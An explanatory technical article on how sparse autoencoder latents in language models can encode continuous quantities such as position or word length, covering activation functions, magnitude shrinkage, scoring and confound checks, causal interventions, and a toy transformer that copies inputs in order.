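# How sparse autoencoder features encode continuous quantities such as position and word length

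## What a sparse autoencoder is and how its activations can carry a quantity

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal states of another neural network, usually a language model, to break those states into parts that a person can interpret. For each token (a word or a piece of one), the language model holds a long vector of numbers, which the SAE approximates as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry belongs to one latent, a unit in the SAE's wide middle layer. Researchers usually label a latent with a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

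A latent outputs a number, and much of what a language model needs to track is quantitative, such as the current token's distance from the start of its sentence, the number of characters already on the line, or the length of a word. A quantity can be encoded in how strongly one latent fires or in which of several neighbouring latents fires, and a label that only names a concept omits it.

### Directions in the residual stream

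The language models discussed here are transformers, which carry one vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from that vector and adds its output back into it. This running sum is the residual stream, an idea that Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced. The residual stream is the most common place to attach an SAE. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 dictionaries on Llama-3.1-8B, some on the residual stream and some on the outputs of single components. Their set includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a component's output from its input instead of rebuilding the vector they read.

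Why should a sum of dictionary entries be a sensible description of such a vector? Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the usual argument. They treat a feature, meaning some property of the input that the network represents, as a direction in the space of activation vectors. A state in which several features are present is then

$$x = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

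where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is its value. Nothing in the formula restricts the values to 0 and 1.

A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to store more features than the space has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

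Features whose directions are not orthogonal interfere with each other. If two directions have a cosine of 0.1, a feature with value 4 along one also produces a reading of 0.4 along the other. A network can still function with this interference while few features are active at once, but the interference makes amounts hard to read, because a small reading may come from a small amount of one feature or a large amount of another.

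### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE attempts to recover the features and their values from $x$ alone. Its encoder computes the activations and its decoder rebuilds the vector:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $f(x)$ is a list with one activation per latent, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most activations to zero and never outputs a negative number. The simplest choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction, so $\hat{x}$ is a fixed bias plus $f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots$. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction latent $i$ reads from, and it need not match $d_i$.

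Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is $\lambda$ times the sum of all activations, and it pushes most of them to zero. This sparsity is needed because there are many more latents than dimensions, so countless combinations of latents could rebuild the same vector. Requiring a sparse combination narrows them down. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*) used up to 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream.

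Bricken and colleagues hold each decoder column at length 1, because otherwise halving every activation and doubling every column would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. This constraint matters for quantities because it makes the activation $f_i$ equal the length of the piece that latent $i$ contributes, in the units of the vector that the SAE rebuilds.

### Strength, or mere presence

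This set-up leads to the usual reading of a latent, in which the direction indicates that a concept is present and the magnitude reflects how strong it is (He et al.). *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which trains SAEs on vision-language-action models, follows the same convention, with a unit-length decoder column for the direction and the activation for the strength.

A stronger, categorical reading is that a latent marks its concept as present or absent, and the size of the activation hardly matters. Few researchers defend this reading explicitly, but simplifications and choices of measurement can imply it. The teaching slides by Işık (2026), *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, treat each feature as a question (is "Michael" present?) with the answer 1 or 0, which is a reasonable simplification for an introduction. Gao and colleagues used 61 classification tasks, all with yes-or-no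 labels, to test whether their SAEs had found known features. They also scored explanations of latents by precision and recall, with activations reduced to 1 if the latent was active and 0 if not. They acknowledged this limitation and added a metric that uses simulated activation values but takes more compute.

Manual labelling has a similar bias. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues asked human raters to judge whether a latent had an explanation, above all for its highest-activating examples. Suppose a latent rises steadily from 0 to 4 over the course of a sentence. Its top examples would all come from the ends of long sentences, so "end of a long sentence" would seem like a good label even though it misses the gradual rise.

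In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argued that a representation is linear if features combine by addition and scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity. Under this definition, a feature can occupy a curve or surface of directions (a feature manifold) rather than a single direction. Scaling the vector changes the feature's intensity, and rotating it along the manifold changes its meaning. Olah was not at all confident that these definitions would last, but the distinction between length and direction is useful for quantities. A model may store an amount as a vector's length or as its angle, and an SAE handles the two quite differently.

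### Three ways to carry a quantity

Let $s$ be the quantity. In the simplest case, the model stores it as length along one unit direction, $x = s\,d$, with $s$ between 0 and 4. A single latent can then reconstruct $x$ exactly if its encoder and decoder directions are both $d$ and both biases are zero, which makes its activation $f = s$. This latent is graded, meaning that the size of its activation carries the information. Recording only whether it fired would make $s = 1.5$ and $s = 4$ look the same.

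Now let $s$ run from −2 to 2. Activations cannot be negative, so the same latent outputs zero for the whole lower half of the range. A partner that reads and writes along $-d$ repairs this:

$$f_+ = \max(s, 0), \quad f_- = \max(-s, 0), \quad \hat{x} = f_+ d - f_- d = s\,d$$

At $s = -1.5$ the partner's activation is 1.5 and the original latent's is 0. The two latents form an antipodal pair. Binarising their activations (1 for active, 0 for not) would preserve only the sign of $s$.

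A single latent can replace the pair if the biases shift the zero point. With an encoder bias of 2 and a decoder bias of $-2d$, one latent with $f = s + 2$ covers the whole range. An L1 penalty discourages this because, if $s$ is spread evenly over the range, the single latent's average activation is 2, while the pair's activations total 1 on average. The decoder bias is also added to the reconstruction at every token, so if a quantity exists only on some tokens, the latent would have to fire at 2 on all the others to cancel the bias.

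Trained SAEs do contain such pairs. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied dense latents, those active on more than 10% of tokens, in SAEs on the language models Gemma 2 and GPT-2. For each latent they looked for a partner and computed

$$\max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(\text{enc}_i, \text{enc}_j) \cdot \cos(\text{dec}_i, \text{dec}_j)$$

Two latents whose encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine of −0.95 score about 0.90. Most dense latents scored high, and the majority of those active on more than 30% of tokens exceeded 0.9. Two near-identical latents would also score high, but Sun and colleagues found no such duplicates. They conclude that the SAE uses two latents to represent one line. Elhage and colleagues also use the phrase "antipodal pair", but for two unrelated features that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions.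 Geometry alone does not distinguish the two cases, so one has to check whether both latents encode the same quantity.

The remaining code is a bank of tuned latents, each of which fires most strongly at one value of $s$ and less on either side. Suppose three latents have their peaks at 10, 20 and 30, and that at $s = 14$ they fire at 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The weighted average of the peaks, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20, is 14. If we record only which latents fire, we can still tell that $s$ lies between 10 and 20. The categorical reading therefore loses the least information here, and each latent can carry an accurate label such as "around 20". But these labels don't show that the latents belong together and have an order.

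A bank requires $x$ to follow a curve as $s$ changes, so that different values of $s$ point in different directions. If $s$ moves $x$ along a straight line, then $W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}$ is a straight-line function of $s$ for every latent, and after ReLU it can rise or fall but never peak in the middle. Even a single tuned latent in a ReLU SAE is therefore a sign of a curve. *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder* (2024) reports tuned units outside language models. Sparse autoencoders trained on images tiled a continuous two-dimensional image space, with each unit covering a patch. The units' decoder weights overlapped although their activity was almost uncorrelated. This is expected of neighbours on a curve, because nearby points on it are nearly parallel. The number of latents needed for a given curve depends on the sparsity penalty.

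A model can also represent presence and amount together. Suppose it writes $x = p + s\,d$ when a word is present and nothing otherwise, with $p = (3, 0)$, $d = (0, 1)$ and $s$ again between 0 and 4. A latent on the horizontal axis fires at 3 whenever the word appears, so "present or absent" fully describes its activation. A latent on the vertical axis fires at $s$, so the same label would leave out the amount. The two latents can separate presence from amount even if $p$ and $d$ are not perpendicular. The presence latent's encoder direction can be perpendicular to $d$, and the amount latent's to $p$, while their decoder directions stay along $p$ and $d$ respectively.

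If $p$ is parallel to $d$, a single latent can encode both the word's presence and the quantity. With $p = 3d$, the vector is $(3 + s)\,d$, and the latent is 0 without the word and ranges from 3 to 7 with it. A label that only names the word would correctly predict whether the latent is active but would omit the quantity.

### What the sparsity rule does to magnitude

All of these sums assumed that the encoder is free to report $s$ exactly. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues point out that an SAE's encoder has two jobs, to detect which latents are active and to estimate how large they are, and that the L1 penalty helps only with detection. Its effect on size is easy to work out. Take one latent with a unit decoder direction, a true value $s$ and no biases in the decoder. The loss is

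$$(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

and its slope, $-2(s - f) + \lambda$, is zero at $f = s - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$ every value loses 0.2, and values below 0.2 vanish. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived this result (with an extra factor, because they divide the squared error by the number of dimensions). For a graded latent the damage is milder than it sounds. The gaps between surviving values are intact, so 2 and 3 are still one unit apart. Ratios suffer more: 0.4 and 4 come out as 0.2 and 3.8, and a tenfold difference has become a nineteenfold one.

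Real SAEs also shrink activations, but they follow the formula less closely. In SAEs on the small language model Pythia-70m, Wright and Sharkey found that reconstructions had between 84% and 89% of the original vectors' length in every layer except the last. They then retrained the decoder and a scaling factor for each latent, without the penalty, to measure how much each latent's activation would increase. The absolute increase was almost unrelated to how strongly a latent fired (a correlation of −0.08), as the formula predicts. But it rose with how often the latent fired (0.57), which the formula does not predict. Assuming a constant loss is therefore a good first guess for a single latent, but it is unreliable for comparing a common latent with a rare one.

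The gated SAEs of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues use separate parts of the encoder to detect a feature and to estimate its size, and apply the penalty only to detection. Their reconstructions showed essentially no shrinkage. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gets much the same result more simply by using JumpReLU in SAEs. JumpReLU sets anything below a threshold $\theta$ to zero and passes anything above it unchanged. The penalty is now $\lambda$ for each active latent, whatever its size. In the one-latent case, dropping a value $s$ adds $s^2$ to the reconstruction error and keeping it adds a penalty of $\lambda$, so the best threshold is $\sqrt{\lambda}$. For example, a penalty of 0.25 gives a threshold of 0.5. The threshold is meant to deal with the interference described earlier. A plain ReLU can screen out small leaks only by lowering the encoder bias,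 which also reduces every genuine value.

A penalty that is the same for every nonzero activation should also make it easier for a latent to take large values on a large share of tokens, as many quantities require. *Jumping Ahead* does report more latents active on over 10% of tokens in JumpReLU SAEs than in gated ones, though they still make up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000 latents. Those latents tended to be harder to interpret, which is some evidence either that they represent nothing meaningful or that raters who look for concepts have trouble recognizing amounts.

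TopK, the rule Gao and colleagues used, keeps the $k$ largest activations at each token and zeroes the rest, with no penalty term. To check for shrinkage, they froze the set of active latents and re-optimised only their values. The values rose on average in ReLU SAEs but showed no upward bias in TopK SAEs. A drawback of TopK is that whether it keeps a value depends on the other latents' activations at that token. The table compares the rules on the same true values. For TopK, it assumes $k = 2$ and two other latents with activations of 1 and 3.

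| True value $s$ | ReLU with L1, $\lambda = 0.4$ | JumpReLU, $\theta = 0.5$ | TopK, $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 4 | 4 |

On another token, where the competing latents are at 0.2 and 0.3, TopK would have kept the 0.8. The same amount can therefore appear as 0.8 in one sentence and 0 in the next, depending on the other latents' activations. He et al. avoid this by training with TopK and then switching to a fixed threshold, set so that $k$ latents are active per token on average instead of exactly $k$ on every token. Competition also makes tuned latents weaker evidence of a curve, because under TopK a latent can drop to 0 partway along a straight line when others exceed it.

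Normalizing the input can remove some information about magnitude before the encoder runs. Gao and colleagues scale every input vector to length 1, and *Beyond Task Success* does so after centring. If $x$ were only $s\,d$, this step would turn every positive $s$ into the same vector. In practice, the residual stream also holds other content. If that content has length 3 and is perpendicular to $d$, the values 1 and 4 become 0.32 and 0.80, so the ratio between them shrinks from 4 to about 2.5. He and colleagues instead divide all vectors by one constant based on their average length, which preserves their relative lengths.

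Feature absorption can also cause a low activation. When two features tend to occur together, a latent for one of them may not fire on some of those occasions because another latent has absorbed that feature's direction. Experiments in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* show that if the magnitudes of the two features vary relative to each other, the latent sometimes fires weakly and sometimes not at all. It would be a mistake to read that weak activation as a quantity.

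For reasons like these, Sun and colleagues did not use JumpReLU activations when they looked for latents that track position in a text. They projected the residual stream onto each latent's decoder direction, which gives a signed number at every token, even when the latent is below its threshold. A strong result from this method establishes that the direction carries the quantity, but not how much of it the latent's own activation preserves, which depends on the threshold's value.

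## How to test whether a latent measures a quantity

Testing whether a latent measures a quantity takes six steps. A researcher labels every token in a body of text with the quantity, plots each latent's activation against it, and ranks the latents by some score. The researcher then repeats the measurement on new text, rules out other quantities that vary with the one being tested, and changes the latent's activation to see how the model's output responds. Researchers can easily stop too early, because a latent that only detects something can score almost as well as one that measures it.

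### Labels and tuning curves

Labelling is simple when a program can compute the quantity from the text, as it can for the number of tokens since the last full stop. The text should cover the quantity's whole range. Most sentences are short, so a random sample contains few tokens 60 places into a sentence, and averages at the high end of the range will be noisy.

The next step is to sort the tokens into bins by value and compute the latent's mean activation in each:

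$$m_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{t \in \text{bin } k} f(t)$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of tokens in bin $k$ and $f(t)$ is the activation on token $t$, zeros included. Plotting these means against the quantity gives the latent's tuning curve. The same method works for two quantities at once. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which applies SAEs to transformers trained on neural recordings, maps mean activation over both the orientation and temporal frequency of a drifting striped pattern. The map for one group of 14 latents showed selective responses, but it averages over the group and could hide differences between the latents.

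The average can also mislead for a single latent. The mean $m_k$ is the share of tokens on which the latent fires multiplied by its mean activation when it fires. Suppose a latent outputs only 0 or 4, and fires on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of tokens at five successive values of the quantity. Its tuning curve is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, the same as that of a latent that outputs exactly those amounts every time. Plotting the firing rate and the mean activation when active as separate curves distinguishes the two latents.

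### Scores, and a five-value example

An SAE has thousands or millions of latents, far too many to inspect by eye, so the tuning curves need a score. The usual one is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces every number by its rank and measures how well the two sets of ranks agree:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (r_t - \bar r)(q_t - \bar q)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (r_t - \bar r)^2 \, \sum_t (q_t - \bar q)^2}}$$

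where $r_t$ is the rank of the quantity at token $t$, $q_t$ is the rank of the activation, and tied values share their average rank. Because only the order counts, $\rho$ is 1 for any latent that always rises with the quantity, whether or not it rises in a straight line. Sun and colleagues also relied on correlation to find candidates in Gemma 2.

Rank correlation alone cannot separate a detector from a measure, and it can miss tuned latents entirely. Suppose the quantity is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on five tokens. A graded latent with activations 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 has a rank correlation of 1. A detector that outputs 4 whenever the quantity exceeds 3 has activations 0, 0, 0, 4, 4. Their ranks are 2, 2, 2, 4.5, 4.5, so the correlation is $7.5/\sqrt{10 \times 7.5} = 0.87$, which most people would take as good evidence of a measure. On real text, where a graded latent is noisy too, the detector could easily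 score higher. A tuned latent with activations 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 scores exactly 0 because its rise and fall cancel.

The variance of the tuning curve across bins does pick up tuned latents:

$$V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (m_k - \bar m)^2$$

with $K$ bins and $\bar m$ the average of their means. It is large whenever the mean activation depends on the quantity, in whatever shape. It also favours latents that fire strongly, so to compare latents one should divide it by the variance of the latent's activation over all tokens. With equal-sized bins, the result is the share of that variation which the bins account for. Small bins inflate it. If a latent has an activation variance of 1 and ignores the quantity, bins of 20 tokens will still produce a $V$ of about 0.05 by chance.

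Recomputing the rank correlation on active tokens only also separates the graded latent from the detector. The graded latent still scores 1, on the values 2 to 5. The detector outputs 4 on both of its active tokens, so its correlation is undefined.

The other check uses $R^2$, the share of the quantity's variance that a straight-line prediction $\hat s$ from the activation explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \hat s_t)^2}{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}$$

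The test computes $R^2$ with the real activations, then with binarised ones, and measures how much it falls. The graded latent predicts the quantity perfectly, so its $R^2$ is 1. After binarising, its activations are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, and the best guess for the quantity is 1 when the latent is off and 3.5 when it is on. The squared errors sum to 5 out of a total of 10, so $R^2$ falls to 0.5. The detector's $R^2$ is 0.75 both before and after binarising.

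| Latent | Activations at 1 to 5 | $\rho$, all tokens | $\rho$, active tokens | $V$ | $R^2$ | $R^2$, binarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Detector | 0, 0, 0, 4, 4 | 0.87 | undefined | 3.84 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Tuned | 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of an antipodal pair | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The latent in the bottom row is half of an antipodal pair whose zero point is 3. It measures its own side of the range perfectly, yet its correlation is barely higher than the detector's and it loses almost no $R^2$ when binarised. Only the correlation among active tokens shows that it is a measure. Subtracting its partner's activation from its own would give −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and restore a perfect score, so one should look for partners before ranking latents. Similarly, a tuned latent should be judged together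 with its neighbours, by predicting the quantity from the whole bank.

### Does the model need the magnitude?

The loss of $R^2$ from binarising a latent measures how much information is discarded, but not whether the model uses that information. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that anyone who explains a latent by a concept must either explain why it fired as strongly as it did or claim that the strength has no significance. Its test inserts a step function at every node of a transformer, which replaces activations below a threshold with their mean and those above it with theirs, and then measures how well the model performs its task. The analogous test for a single SAE latent would be to replace all its nonzero activations with their mean and check whether the language model's predictions get worse.

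Some latents would probably be unharmed by such a test. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied SAEs to a model that reconstructs 3D objects and found that the activations approximated a set of discrete states. A histogram of a latent's nonzero activations is a quick way to check for such states. Separate clumps suggest discrete states, while a continuous spread is consistent with a quantity.

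A test can also treat information in the magnitude as a defect. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) binarises activations before matching latents to annotated concepts, and deliberately penalises a latent whose magnitude encodes several distinct concepts. This makes sense when the annotations are yes-or-no and the goal is one latent per concept. But for a graded latent, such as one that tracks position, the score would depend mostly on where an annotator drew the line between "early" and "late", so a low score wouldn't show that the latent mixes distinct concepts.

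### Fresh text and confounds

Ranking many latents and keeping the best one inflates its score. If a latent is unrelated to the quantity, its rank correlation on $N$ independent tokens varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N-1}$, which is 0.03 for 1,000 tokens. The highest correlation among 16,000 unrelated latents will be about four standard deviations above zero, at roughly 0.13. Tokens from one document resemble each other, so the effective $N$ is smaller than the token count and the chance maximum is higher. Choosing latents on one set of documents and reporting their scores on another avoids this inflation. The split should be by document because splitting by token would put neighbouring words from the same sentence in both sets. Correlations among active tokens can be much noisier, since a rare latent may have only 30 of them, which gives a standard deviation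 of 0.19.

A score that survives on fresh text may still belong to a different quantity. Long words, for example, tend to be rare, so a latent that tracks rarity will correlate with length. Partial correlation estimates what is left of the relationship between a quantity $s$ and an activation $f$ once a third variable $z$ has accounted for its part:

$$r_{sf \cdot z} = \frac{r_{sf} - r_{sz}\, r_{fz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sz}^2)(1 - r_{fz}^2)}}$$

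Suppose a latent correlates at 0.6 with word length and at 0.7 with rarity, and length and rarity correlate with each other at 0.8. These figures are invented but not extreme. Controlling for rarity reduces the latent's correlation with length from 0.6 to a partial correlation of $0.04 / 0.43$, or about 0.09.

The formula also has a rank version, which uses ranks in place of raw values. Both versions remove only the linear part of the confound's influence, and like ordinary correlation, they miss tuned latents. Comparing tokens that share the same value of $z$, and drawing a separate tuning curve for each value, avoids both problems but requires more text. If two quantities always vary together in natural text, even this fails, and the researcher has to write artificial text in which they vary independently.

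The quantity may also be a property of the text that an SAE would find in any network. To control for this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in their transformer and trained an SAE on the result. The SAE still produced many latents for single tokens, such as "span" or "file", but they could make little sense of most of the others. A latent for a quantity that the token itself fixes, such as its number of letters, might therefore appear even in a shuffled model, but a latent for a count across many tokens would be more surprising.

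### Magnitude as confidence or typicality

Even if a latent passes all of these tests, so that its magnitude varies and the variation matters, it could still represent an ordinary concept rather than a quantity. Its magnitude may reflect the model's confidence that the concept applies, or how typical the example is.

The best-known evidence comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 activations of each of four latents with simple labels, including the Golden Gate Bridge and transit infrastructure. The ratings ran from 0, meaning the label is irrelevant to the text, to 3, meaning it cleanly identifies the activating words. The labels fitted strong activations very well, but the fit got worse as activations weakened. For instance, the Golden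 Gate Bridge latent fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

The same decline appears in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, where a program could check the label exactly. One of their latents responds to Arabic script. Only 25% of the tokens that barely activate it are Arabic, compared with 98% of those that activate it above 5. Even 25% is nearly 200 times the rate in the training data, where 0.13% of tokens are Arabic.

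Templeton and colleagues suggest that the decline could reflect confidence, typicality, an imperfect dictionary, interference from other features, or labels that slightly misdescribe the latent. Confidence seems unlikely to explain the decline for Arabic script, because a token's script is seldom in doubt. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent may lie at a slight angle to the ideal direction, which would make its weak activations inconsistent.

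For quantities, the most important explanation is a slightly wrong label. In the earlier example, a latent's activation rises through a sentence, but the latent is labeled "end of a long sentence". A rater would give its strong activations a 3 and its weak ones a 0 or 1, and the plot would look just like the published ones. Falling specificity therefore cannot establish that magnitude means confidence, because we would expect the same pattern from a scale with a bad label. The four published latents cannot be used to estimate how common this is, because they were chosen for their straightforward interpretations and none is labeled as an amount.

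In many cases, relabelling a latent as a quantity settles whether it measures one. If it does, the right label should fit its weak activations as accurately as its strong ones, with weaker activations corresponding to smaller amounts. This order should hold even among the weakest third of active tokens, where an activation of 0.4 should still go with a larger amount than 0.2. Interference would leave no such order. The activation should also track the quantity on tokens where the concept clearly applies. A latent that tracks the model's confidence would pass every check for being graded, because confidence is itself a quantity. Where researchers can estimate confidence, for example from the model's output probabilities, they should control for it as a confound.

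Weak activations can also be noise. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a latent in a skip-transcoder (a transcoder with an added linear path from input to output) trained on the small language model SmolLM2-135M. In the top 70% of its activation range, the latent fires inside Python docstrings. Lower in the range, it fires on many kinds of text unrelated to code, and those examples don't appear to form a scale.

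Quirke and colleagues also trained coders in which every activation had to be 0 or 1. The average latent became easier to explain, but reconstruction got worse, so the magnitudes had been carrying information. Some of the binary latents fired on more than half of all tokens and were hard to interpret. The researchers suspect that these latents took over information previously held by weak activations. When they weighted the interpretability scores by how often each latent fires, the binary coders often scored lower than the continuous ones, although a single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B still favoured the binary version. They do not recommend binary coders for most purposes, and they suggest mixing binary and continuous latents because they think some concepts are best expressed as continuous values.

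### Why top examples and automatic labels hide a scale

Standard labelling tools are likely to mislabel a latent that encodes a scale. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. In the basic labelling method they describe, researchers show a language model some texts on which a latent has a high value and some on which it has a low value, then ask what the high-value texts share. For a graded latent, this method, like manual labelling, will produce a concept that holds at the top of the scale, because the comparison leaves out texts from the middle. Templeton and colleagues print examples from the top 20 inputs for each latent, though they also link to random samples.

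Whether scoring the label afterwards exposes the error depends on the scoring examples. If they mix top activations with random text, a sparse latent will be zero on nearly all of the random text. Bricken and colleagues point out that such a test only checks whether the label can distinguish large activations from none. The label "end of a long sentence" would therefore score well. They instead divided each latent's range into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. For their automated score, a language model used the label to predict activations on 540 tokens per latent, and they computed Spearman's correlation between the predicted and true values. A label that describes only the top of a scale scores lower under this method.

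Yes-or-no questions can't test whether a label gets the scale right, even when the examples cover the full activation range. Quirke and colleagues drew examples from every tenth of the range but asked only whether a text or a highlighted token activates the latent. A label that gets the scale backwards could still lead to correct answers every time. Asking for a magnitude in ten bins, scaled to the latent's maximum, is better, but *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) explains that this method is sensitive to outliers. If ordinary activations run from 0 to 4 and one outlier reaches 40, each bin is 4 wide and the entire ordinary range falls into the lowest bin.

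Zhang and Wang replace the bins with a ranking. The judge sees the label and three examples, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the latent's distribution, and must put them in order. To compare scoring methods, they took 80 synthetic latents and gave each a correct explanation and an incorrect one that swapped high and middle activations but described the latent as active on the same inputs. Ranking preferred the correct explanation for all 80 latents, the ten-bin method for 67, and yes-or-no scoring for at most 22. This is strong, direct evidence that yes-or-no scores don't measure scale, although synthetic latents are cleaner than real ones.

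Across more than 600 real SAEs, the judge got the exact order right 64.1% of the time for most latents and 61.8% for the quarter that contributes the largest share of total activation. Guessing would yield 17%. Ordinary labels therefore predict magnitude fairly well, but typicality would produce the same result, so these scores are weak evidence about how many latents are scales. Zhang and Wang take the lower score of the dominant latents as a sign that these latents mix several meanings. Labels that omit a scale could also lower the score, because the labels still come from high-activation examples. Automatic labels have omitted the quantity for some latents that track position in a line.

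For a computable quantity, measuring the latent's tuning curve directly is simpler than starting from its label. Labels are mainly useful for suggesting quantities that nobody has thought to compute, and for that the labelling model needs examples from every activation level, with their activations.

### Dose and response

The evidence so far is correlational. An SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations, so a latent can track a quantity that the rest of the model ignores. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) argue that labels inferred from activation patterns leave out a latent's causal role, which they test by ablation, removing the latent's contribution and observing what changes. Ablation compares only the natural activation with zero, so it can show that the latent matters without showing that the size of its activation does.

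A dose-response test tries several. To change a latent's activation from $f$ to $f'$, one edits the vector it came from:

$$x' = x + (f' - f)\,d$$

where $d$ is the latent's decoder direction. This leaves the rest of the vector alone, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. One then runs the remaining layers and records the output for each value of $f'$.

If a latent's effect on the output grows with its activation, that does not by itself show that the latent measures a quantity. Bricken and colleagues found that removing the Arabic latent hurt the model's predictions more where the latent had been more active. But in their one-layer model, a latent's effect on the output scores is linear apart from a rescaling step, so doubling the activation roughly doubles the effect for any latent, including a pure detector.

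An informative test is to edit the latent's activation and check whether the model behaves as though the quantity itself had changed. In the five-value example, the graded latent has an activation of 1 on a token where the quantity is 2. Setting the activation to 3 should make the model act as it does on ordinary tokens where the quantity is 4. If the model normally gives a full stop a 5% chance at 2 and a 20% chance at 4, the edit should move the probability from 5% towards 20%. The probability may not reach 20% if other latents also encode the quantity and still reflect its old value. Changing unrelated latents by the same amount shows how much of the shift any disturbance of that size would cause.

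Interventions should keep the latent's activation within the range it takes on real text. Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum activation, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. They also experimented with a latent for errors in code. Setting it to a high value made the model invent an error message for a correct program, and setting it to a large negative value on a faulty program made the model predict the output the program would have given without the bug. These experiments are persuasive evidence of what the latents represent, but they were not designed to test whether half the activation represents half as much of it.

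A tuned latent needs a different edit. To move the quantity from 10 to 30, one has to turn down the latent that peaks at 10 and turn up the one that peaks at 30, because raising the first latent's activation does not signal a larger quantity. For an antipodal pair, crossing the zero point means reducing one latent's activation to zero before raising the other's.

The clearest test measures an outcome that depends on the quantity and little else. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* gives an example from a toy transformer that copies its inputs in order, where scaling one graded latent makes many of the outputs swap places.

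## The order of two inputs in a small transformer

This toy transformer takes two symbols, compresses them into an activation vector, and must output them in their original order. The task is called ordered bigram copying (a bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens). Larger models also have to preserve order. In a path-finding problem, for example, a step from node A to node B differs from a step from B to A. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* starts from the observation that transformers trained on graph problems can compress such sequences into vectors of a fixed size.

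Simply adding the two symbols' vectors would lose their order, because A + B and B + A are the same vector. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe this problem and a way around it called additive matrix binding. The network applies a different matrix to each place before adding:

$$x = M_1 a + M_2 b$$

Here $a$ is the vector of the first symbol and $b$ is the vector of the second. Swapping the symbols gives $M_1 b + M_2 a$, which is generally a different vector. Each symbol now has one direction for coming first and another for coming second. With 100 symbols, an SAE could use 200 latents ("A first", "A second" and so on), and the two active latents would be enough to identify the ordered pair. According to *Investigating Relational Composition*, Wattenberg and Viégas argue more broadly that interpreting a model through its features is incomplete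 without an account of how the model represents relationships between those features.

*Order by Scale*, very probably the source of the toy model, found that a transformer can also learn to store the order of its inputs in how strongly each one contributes to a sum. Its transformer is attention-only, meaning it lacks the layers that normally process each token's vector separately.

### Order as relative magnitude

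The weights in that sum come from attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. An attention head assigns a nonnegative weight to each token it can read from, and the weights add up to 1. The head then returns a weighted average, which *Approximation of relation functions and attention mechanisms* (2024) calls a convex combination of the inputs. In a standard transformer, the head also multiplies each vector by a matrix, but it uses the same matrix for every token. Additive matrix binding would therefore normally take two heads, one for each place. A single head can still distinguish the places by attending to one more than the other.

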